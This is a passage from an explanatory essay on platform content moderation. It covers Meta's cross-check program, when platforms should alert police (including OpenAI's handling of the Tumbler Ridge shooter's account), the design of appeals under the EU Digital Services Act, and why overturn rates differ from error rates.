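In late 2021, Meta added a second kind of cross-check, for which software could select any user's post. Listed accounts still had priority. If nobody reviewed one of the other posts within two to four days, Meta applied the original decision. When reviewers did examine these posts, they cleared 70% to 80% of them. The posts they didn't reach in time had probably ranked lower for risk of a mistake, so fewer of them may have been harmless, but Meta almost certainly removed many that a second reviewer would have saved. Someone who is not on a list might do better by knowing an employee, as the journalist in the Board's account decision did.

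Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five, and promised to study one. It agreed to clear its backlog and to use reviewers who speak the language wherever possible. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage people to game the system. It also refused to publish how many views violating posts received during delays, the figure that would best show the harm.

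The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) says that Meta has since cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut the time to a decision by 96% for 90% of cases. At that rate, a five-day case would take about five hours. But the figure leaves out the other 10% of cases, which could include the very slow ones. Meta also cut by 55% a separate list of accounts exempt from particular kinds of enforcement.

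In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) reports that the result included more investment in Dynamic Multi Review. The Board's five-year report credits Meta with having "addressed bias" in the system. But the Board was partly judging the success of its own advice, and outsiders have little to check its verdict against without the figures Meta refused to publish.

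### When should a platform contact the police?

The hardest escalations concern a possible attack outside the platform. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. ChatGPT is a chatbot, not a social network, but OpenAI's staff faced the same question that the hypothetical reviewer is now escalating.

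OpenAI staff considered referring the account to the police in 2025 but decided against it, the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). According to Seek Your Sounds, the company judged that the activity didn't meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". One reason OpenAI gave for not referring more people was that a police visit can be distressing for the account holder.

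The staff had to decide without knowing that the attack would happen. The early reports described the conversations only as raising alarm about possible violence, which isn't enough to judge whether a careful person should have seen more in them. The threshold is easier to criticise, because someone can plan an attack for months, and the risk can be serious long before it is imminent.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the police do next. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone, *r* the chance that a referral would prevent it, and *H* the harm of the attack, measured in needless police visits. A referral makes sense when:

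*p* × *r* × *H* > 1 − *p*

If *H* is 10,000 and police who get a referral prevent one attack in ten, a platform should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If platforms sent so many names that the police could prevent only one attack in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and no reviewer can tell 0.1% from 1% by reading messages. Still, the example suggests that a platform should refer people well before an attack is likely, and that sending the police many weak referrals would undo much of the benefit.

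The ban gave little protection. The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police announced the shooter's name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A ban can make things worse if staff take no further action, because they may no longer be able to see what the person writes. The case view should have the reviewer decide separately whether to close the account and whether to tell someone about its owner.

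The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI attended a planned meeting with its officials the day after the attack without mentioning the account, then asked them the next day for an RCMP contact. If so, the people handling the case seem to have had no police contact ready. An emergency team should keep a list of police contacts for every country where the platform operates and regularly check that someone answers.

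Later that month, OpenAI said it had changed its rules in ways that would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the new rules work well, because referring every violent conversation to the police would have had the same result.

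OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW. The New York Times (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The survivors argue that the company should have told the police when it closed the account.

In the United States, a provider may give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must promptly inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Front-line reviewers should not interpret these laws alone, so the emergency team needs a lawyer on call, including at night.

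### Too few escalations, and too many

A reviewer has several reasons not to escalate even when she should, and the most obvious is time. At the Snapchat moderators' average of 18 seconds per post, she could judge ten posts in the three minutes it takes to write a decent escalation note. If her manager measures posts per hour, each careful referral makes her look less productive.

Accuracy scores can also discourage reviewers from escalating. Suppose an auditor marks each decision right or wrong and counts an escalation as no decision, or as a mistake if the specialist finds the case easy. A reviewer will then score better by guessing than by escalating. And if she never learns what happened to the cases she escalated, she can't tell which ones were worth escalating.

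Platforms can change most of this:

- Leave time spent on escalations out of speed targets.
- Don't penalise a reasonable escalation that turns out to be harmless.
- Audit some cases that reviewers decided alone, and check whether they should have escalated them.
- Send every outcome back to the reviewer.

Escalating everything would also fail, because specialists couldn't keep up. Suppose the invented platform's 1,899 threat flags arrive in one day, and a specialist needs 20 minutes per case, or 24 cases in an eight-hour shift. If reviewers escalate 2% of flags, two specialists can handle the 38 cases. If they escalate 30%, the platform needs 24 specialists for 570 cases. With only two, 522 cases, possibly including the one from Mill Road, would be left over on the first day.

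The losses assigned earlier help to show which cases deserve a specialist's time. Before the woman answered, the reviewer put the chance of a real threat at 72%, leaving a 28% chance that the reply was harmless. Removing the reply then had an expected loss of 0.28 × 1 = 0.28. Closing the account had an expected loss of 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, and leaving it open 0.72 × 4 = 2.88. A specialist who always knew the truth could have prevented an expected loss of about 0.28 on the reply and 2.8 on the account, so asking about the account was worth up to ten times as much. In the match version, where the chance of a real threat was 2%, leaving the reply up had an expected loss of only 0.08, so there was little point in asking anyone.

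This calculation leaves out the harm that happens during the wait. A routine question about whether to close a locked account can wait until morning, but a reviewer must escalate immediately if an attack might happen that night.

### What to send with the case

A specialist who gets only a link and the word "threat?" has to start again. The note should let them answer without repeating the reviewer's work. For the invented case, it could read:

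- **Question:** Is this woman in danger tonight, and should we contact the police?
- **Evidence seen:** The reply, her post about leaving a partner, the rest of the thread, and her answer, which names Mill Road. No unfamiliar logins on the author's account.
- **Missing:** Who the author is, whether he knows the address, and whether he has other accounts.
- **Provisional view:** Probably a real threat, about 91%. He could be a friend joking about the move.
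- **Deadline:** 15 minutes, because the reply says "tonight".
- **Visibility:** His reply is down. Her answer is hidden from everyone but her because it gives her location. The platform has kept copies of both.

The escalation note should leave out irrelevant history, such as old copyright strikes. The specialist should usually form a view before reading the reviewer's, but in an emergency the team needs everything at once.

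Reviewers should state in every escalation whether the item stays visible, since Meta's cross-check program left posts up by default while people discussed them. Meta says it now removes some extremely serious material during extra review and reduces the visibility of some other posts. A sensible default is to hide a possible threat, an intimate image or a home address immediately, and to leave up a political post whose only problem is an unclear rule. If the deadline passes without an answer, the software should send the case to a named person on duty and keep any possible threat hidden.

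On the invented platform, the emergency team finds that the author has the same surname as the man in the woman's old photographs. He could be the man's brother, so this isn't proof, but the team has a likely target, a time and a place. It calls the local police and tells them what it knows, including that the message could still be a joke, so that the officers don't treat a guess as a fact. It also sends the woman the emergency number and explains why her answer is hidden and how she can delete it. Then it tells the reviewer that the police have the case and asks her to keep the account locked.

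## What should the reviewer of an appeal see?

In a variation on the match version of the invented case, the other user deleted "Rematch at nine" before the first reviewer opened the case, and the platform had kept no copy. She saw only the three-word reply and one valid strike. She estimated a 34% chance that the threat was real and removed the reply because that was above the 20% threshold. The account got another strike but stayed open.

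The author now appeals. If the second reviewer opens the same case view, she will see the same three words and probably make the same decision. The author has an invitation that would clear him, but he needs a way to submit it.

### What can a second review add?

An appeal can provide a different reviewer, more time, more of the conversation, and the user's own explanation and evidence. A different reviewer helps when the first one misread the post or chose the wrong rule, but helps much less when neither has seen the relevant evidence.

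Suppose users appeal 1,000 wrong removals, and a second reviewer corrects 80% of the mistakes she has enough information to recognise. If she has enough information in every case, she restores 800 posts. But if half the mistakes happened because the parent post was missing, and it is still missing on appeal, she restores only 400, which is 80% of the other 500. If users could supply the parent post in 300 of the cases where it is missing, she would restore another 240.

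A second review without new information can do more harm than rejecting every appeal. Suppose users appeal the removal of 1,000 replies, of which 400 are harmless and 600 are real threats, and the second reviewer judges 80% of each kind correctly. She restores 320 harmless replies and 120 threats. On the earlier scale, a wrong removal counts as 1 and a missed threat as 4. Her errors add up to 560, with 80 for the harmless replies she leaves down and 480 for the threats she restores. Rejecting every appeal would leave all 400 harmless replies down, for a total of 400.

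If new evidence raised her accuracy to 95%, the total would fall to 140. She could also avoid some of the harm by restoring a reply only when the chance that it is a threat is below 20%, instead of whenever she thinks it is probably a joke.

Closed accounts are different because a wrong closure counts as a loss of 10. With the same 400 wrong decisions, rejecting every appeal would give a total loss of 4,000, and the reviewer who is right 80% of the time would reduce that to 1,280. So even a fairly ordinary second review is worth having when an account has been closed.

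In its 2026 decision on the account that threatened a journalist, the Oversight Board objected to appeals in which a platform's software simply repeats its first check, "expecting different results with the same inputs". A language model might answer differently on a second run, but if only chance has changed, the new answer is no more trustworthy than the old one.

The Board wants platforms to use better AI models in appeals, ones that take users' written submissions into account, and to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation can close an account. Platforms need to choose the edge cases carefully. If the classifier that made the mistake is also used to decide which appeals are difficult, a joke that it scored at 0.99 will look like an easy case and never reach a person.

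### What European law requires

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge, for at least six months. They can complain about removals, reduced visibility, suspensions, account closures and the loss of advertising income, according to *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the law published by the compliance company Prighter.

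People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. A woman who reported a threat might know that its author has been waiting outside her office, so her explanation can matter as much as the author's.

Article 20 sets several conditions for handling these complaints:

- The system must be easy to use and must "enable and facilitate" complaints that are precise and "adequately substantiated".
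- The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way.
- If a complaint contains sufficient grounds to show that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.
- The user must get a reasoned decision and information about outside bodies that can hear the dispute.
- The platform must take these decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

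A platform's duty to reverse a decision depends on what the complaint contains. If the form has no space for an explanation, users will rarely be able to give the grounds that trigger this duty.

### Must a person read every complaint?

Lawyers disagree about the last condition. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person doesn't have to read every complaint. They point to the word "supervision", which leaves room for staff to oversee the process from a distance. They also rely on the Act's preamble, under which complaint systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used" (*Recital DSA 58*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). They read this as requiring human review of the system, not of every complaint.

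The text of Article 20 also supports a stricter reading, in which a person must be involved in each decision. The ban on purely automated decisions applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", and paragraph 5 concerns the reasoned decision that each user receives. If software rejects a complaint without human involvement, that looks like a decision taken solely by automated means, however carefully staff supervise the software in general. The stricter reading probably fits the wording better, although it leaves open how much the person has to do.

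Meta promises that a person will make the final decision only on appeals against disabled accounts. That could satisfy Article 20 on Griffin and Stallman's reading, if qualified staff supervise the other appeals. The stricter reading would also require a person to help decide an EU user's appeal against the removal of a single post.

Griffin and Stallman have practical objections to the stricter reading too. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even if only a small share of those removals were appealed, reviewing them would be a lot of work. They expect overworked moderators to approve most of the software's decisions after a quick glance. They also doubt that having a badly paid worker on another continent look at someone's post for a few seconds respects that person's dignity.

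The workload may be more manageable than this suggests. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures that very large platforms reported under the Act for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints. At three minutes each, those complaints would take about 2.3 million hours. If a reviewer spends 900 hours on cases in six months, the platforms would need about 2,500 reviewers in total. By comparison, Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators alone at 15,000 worldwide.

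This estimate is rough because it leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes, and ignores the work of finding reviewers for two dozen languages. People might also appeal more often if they thought a person would read their appeals. Still, human review of every EU complaint looks expensive but possible, so the stronger objection is that a reviewer who sees too little or has too little time will approve the software's mistakes.

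### Can appeals repair a mistake that software repeats?

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek criticises lawmakers for treating moderation as a series of individual decisions that can each be corrected later. She argues that many mistakes come from earlier choices about rules, thresholds, training data and staffing. A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't change those choices or help people who don't appeal.

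Griffin and Stallman therefore want policy experts to study representative samples of decisions instead, with information about what triggered each flag. The experts' corrections should go back into the software. If a classifier confuses news about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, for example, a reviewer could identify the features that distinguish them. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-trained and better-paid group of reviewers do this carefully than a large group skim every complaint.

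The Colombian police cartoon is good evidence for Douek's argument, because 210 successful appeals didn't get the image out of Meta's bank.

But in the same case, individual appeals were the clearest sign that something was wrong with the bank. A sample of a few thousand removals from across Facebook might not have included the cartoon at all. Meta's failure was not acting on the pattern in those appeals.

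A second reply to Douek is that a better system next year won't help someone who has lost an account today. Griffin and Stallman accept this, and think most people who completely lose access to a platform should be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. If a classifier caused the mistake, staff should also correct the labels on the training examples that led to it.

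Experts who check a sample of removals need at least as much context as the reviewer of an appeal. If they study 5,000 removals without seeing the parent posts, they will repeat the mistakes caused by that missing context and report that the classifier is accurate.

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should record what was missing or wrong in the first review, such as "parent post unavailable", "quotation" or "bad translation". If 40 of a week's 100 successful appeals are labeled "parent post unavailable", engineers should start saving parent posts, which will also help people who never appeal.

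### Letting the user explain

The author of a flagged post often knows things that no reviewer could find. He may know that the other person is his brother, that the insult is a song lyric, or that the photograph comes from a police training course.

Until recently, many users had no way to tell Meta any of this. In October 2025, after an investigation with the Irish regulator, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram failed to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU’s internet transparency rules* (2025) reports that neither service appeared to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to an appeal. Meta still had a chance to respond to the finding.

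The case ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026, when the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* lists the changes for appeals: a text box for the user's explanation and the option to attach up to three files.

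Meta avoided an EU fine after pledging changes that it said would allow "more detailed appeals", according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*. The outcome isn't a final ruling that Meta broke the law, and it doesn't decide whether a person must read each complaint. The changes are for users in the EU, so users elsewhere may have to wait longer for them.

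A text box helps only if the second reviewer sees what the user wrote in it. That text should appear beside the post, together with the rule the user supposedly broke.

The Oversight Board wants users to be able to give written reasons too, and to keep access to the platform's justification and any exceptions in the policy after they lose the account. Otherwise they have to guess what to explain, as several of the banned business owners did. The Board also suggests that platforms try letting users choose tags such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting". A tag is easy to tick, so it is weak evidence that a post is satire, but the reviewer can use it to see which exception to check.

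#### Asking for more detail

Asking people for more information can also cut the number of appeals. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with volunteer Reddit moderators to design *AppealMod* for this purpose. Banned users who appealed had to provide more information before a moderator would see their case. The researchers tested the system in a four-month randomised experiment in a community of more than 29 million users.

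Moderators who used AppealMod saw only 30% of the appeals that users started, and less than 10% of those with toxic wording, which spared them a lot of abuse. They still granted about as many appeals as in the control group. This suggests that most of the users who gave up on their appeals would have lost anyway.

The result is less reassuring about which users gave up. The number of successful appeals could stay the same even if users with good cases but poor English abandoned the form while fluent users with weaker cases completed it. The experiment also can't show whether the moderators were right to grant the appeals they did.

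A large platform couldn't simply copy this in the EU. Article 20 requires a system that is easy to use, and the preamble rules out formal requirements such as citing a specific legal provision. One short question, "What did we misunderstand?", would probably be acceptable, but a compulsory questionnaire might not be. The platform should also let people leave the answer blank without penalty.

Reviewers should give more weight to facts they can check than to good writing, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for a persuasive appeal. "He's my brother, and we've joked like this since March" is more useful than three polished paragraphs about freedom of speech because it gives the reviewer something to look up.

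### How often do appeals succeed?

In Maynard's count, platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%. The count comes from a personal blog and rests on what the platforms reported about themselves, but it is the most recent overall figure, and it varies a great deal between services:

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Share reversed |
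|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The shops mostly deal with sellers whose products they have taken down, which has little in common with judging a threat. Maynard also warns that platforms define a complaint differently. People who report posts can complain too, so some of these reversals must involve content the platform first left up and then removed. The 39.1% therefore includes both wrong removals and missed violations.

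YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that its reviewers are reluctant to reverse them, or that it gets a lot of hopeless appeals. Some evidence supports the last explanation. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, over 90% of the total for all the very large platforms. But if the same software rejects someone's honest appeal five times, its records will make that person look like an abuser of the system. A platform should have a person read at least one of the rejected complaints before it suspends anybody's right to appeal.

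#### What happens outside the platform

If the platform rejects a complaint, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled on 7,770 of them, and platforms lost 6,641, or 85.5%.

Users may have won many of these cases by default, so their winning six out of seven doesn't mean that platforms were wrong that often. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that hears disputes about several large platforms, began taking cases in November 2024. Courthouse News reports that nearly two-thirds of users' early wins there were default decisions, made because the platform failed to provide the disputed post and the Centre had nothing to review. When the platform did supply the post, users won about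 half the time.

Defaults can raise the overall rate considerably. Suppose a body decides 400 disputes, and platforms send the post in only 200 of them. Users win 100 of those 200 and win the other 200 by default. They have then won 300 of 400 disputes, or 75%, but only half of the disputes that anyone could examine. Maynard's 85.5% covers other bodies and a later period, so the same split may not apply, but defaults could easily account for much of that figure.

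The results for cases with content are more useful. Appeals Centre Europe says in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that it overturned around two-thirds of the decisions it reviewed on restricted goods and services, and more than half of those on adult nudity and sexual activity. These rates are high, even for cases that people cared enough about to take to an outside body.

A default decision is a reasonable way to stop a platform from winning an appeal by not responding. But it isn't evidence that the post was harmless, so engineers shouldn't use it to train a classifier. If the post was a real threat and the platform followed the decision and restored it, that would also be bad for the person threatened. Platforms should send an outside body the same file that their own second reviewer saw, including the parent post, the user's explanation and the exact rule, with other people's names replaced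 by labels.

These bodies are also too slow for anything urgent. The Centre's typical case had taken about two months, and by August 2025 its new disputes still took 19 days on average.

### Why an overturn rate isn't an error rate

The overturn rate covers only the decisions that somebody appealed. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and reviewers reverse 2,000 of those. The overturn rate is 40%, but the platform knows only that 2% of all its removals were wrong, because nobody has checked the 95,000 that users didn't appeal.

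The true error rate could be close to 2% or far above it. This table assumes that reviewers decided every appeal correctly:

| Wrong removals among those nobody appealed | Total wrong removals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,950 | 3% |
| 10% | 11,500 | 11.5% |
| 40% | 40,000 | 40% |

People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 40%. But many of them don't bother or never find the appeal button. Reviewers who see too little may also reject valid appeals or restore real threats, so even the 2,000 figure is uncertain.

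The overturn rate can also change even if the first decisions don't. In the AppealMod experiment, moderators granted about the same number of appeals after reading only 30% of them, so the share granted among those they read must have more than tripled. A platform that made its appeal form longer could see a similar jump, and a newspaper might wrongly report that its moderation had got much worse.

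To estimate the error rate, a platform has to take a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed, and have careful reviewers judge them with full context. If they found 80 mistakes in 1,000 removals, the error rate would be about 8%, give or take a couple of percentage points. Comparing this error rate with the overturn rate would also help show whether people whose posts or accounts were wrongly removed are managing to appeal.

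### Should the second reviewer see the first decision?

The second reviewer may defer to the first, much as reviewers can defer to a classifier. If she properly examines only half of the 1,000 wrong removals in the earlier example and accepts the first decision in the rest, she corrects 400 instead of 800, which is as bad as losing the parent post in half the cases.

Hiding the first decision from the reviewer is only a partial remedy, because she knows from the appeal that somebody removed the post. The platform could mix appeals with new flags so that she can't tell them apart, but the user's statement would usually show her which cases are appeals.

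Hiding everything would also deprive the second reviewer of evidence. The first reviewer may have found that the same account sent the threat to six people, and a second reviewer who doesn't know this could restore the post. She also needs to know which rule the platform applied, because the user's explanation responds to that rule and Article 20 entitles the user to a reasoned decision.

The best compromise is to pass on the evidence and hold back the opinion. The second reviewer should first see:

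- The post, its parent and the relevant exchanges between the two users.
- The user's explanation and files, or those of the person who reported the post.
- Facts that the first reviewer found, without her conclusion.
- The rule and its exceptions.
- A note of anything that was missing the first time.

The appeal reviewer should record her own finding before she sees the first decision, the reasons for it, and the classifier's score. If she disagrees with the first reviewer about whether a threat is real, a third person should decide, because restoring a real threat is more dangerous than leaving a harmless post down. For a low-risk post, her decision can replace the first one.

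This takes extra time, and nobody seems to have tested it with appeals against content decisions. A platform could test it fairly cheaply by showing the first decision to half its appeal reviewers and hiding it from the rest, using seeded cases with known answers. If both groups corrected the same number of mistakes, there would be no reason to hide the first decision.

### The match invitation

In the invented case, the appeal form has a space to explain what the platform misunderstood. The author writes, "We play online most Thursdays, and I was answering a challenge." He attaches a private message that the other user sent him that afternoon: "Rematch tonight? Nine o'clock, usual server."

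How he attaches it matters, because the second reviewer can't be sure that an uploaded screenshot is genuine. If people making real threats sent screenshots like this a tenth as often as people making jokes, the chance that the reply is a threat would fall from 34% to 5%. If fakes were so common that people making threats sent such screenshots half as often as people making jokes, the chance would fall only to 21%, and the reply would stay down.

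The form should therefore let him choose the message from his own inbox, so that the platform supplies the original with its sender and time. The second reviewer can then treat the invitation much like the missing parent post. With the earlier ratio of 30, the chance of a real threat falls to about 2%. The reviewer doesn't need to read the rest of the two users' messages.

The same invitation would be much weaker evidence in the break-up version, because it wouldn't explain why he wrote "you're dead tonight" under a woman's post about moving out, or why she answered that he was scaring her. The reply and her profile should stay hidden while someone considers his appeal. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, recommends in its comment *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* weighing the rights of everyone involved,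 and the risks to them, before restricting an account during an appeal. Here the woman's safety clearly justifies keeping the block on contact.

In the match version, the second reviewer restores the reply and tells the author that the invitation changed the decision. She checks that the software has also removed the new strike, and she records the cause as "parent post unavailable". She sends the engineers a list of other replies that reviewers removed that week after the parent post had disappeared, because most of those authors won't have appealed.
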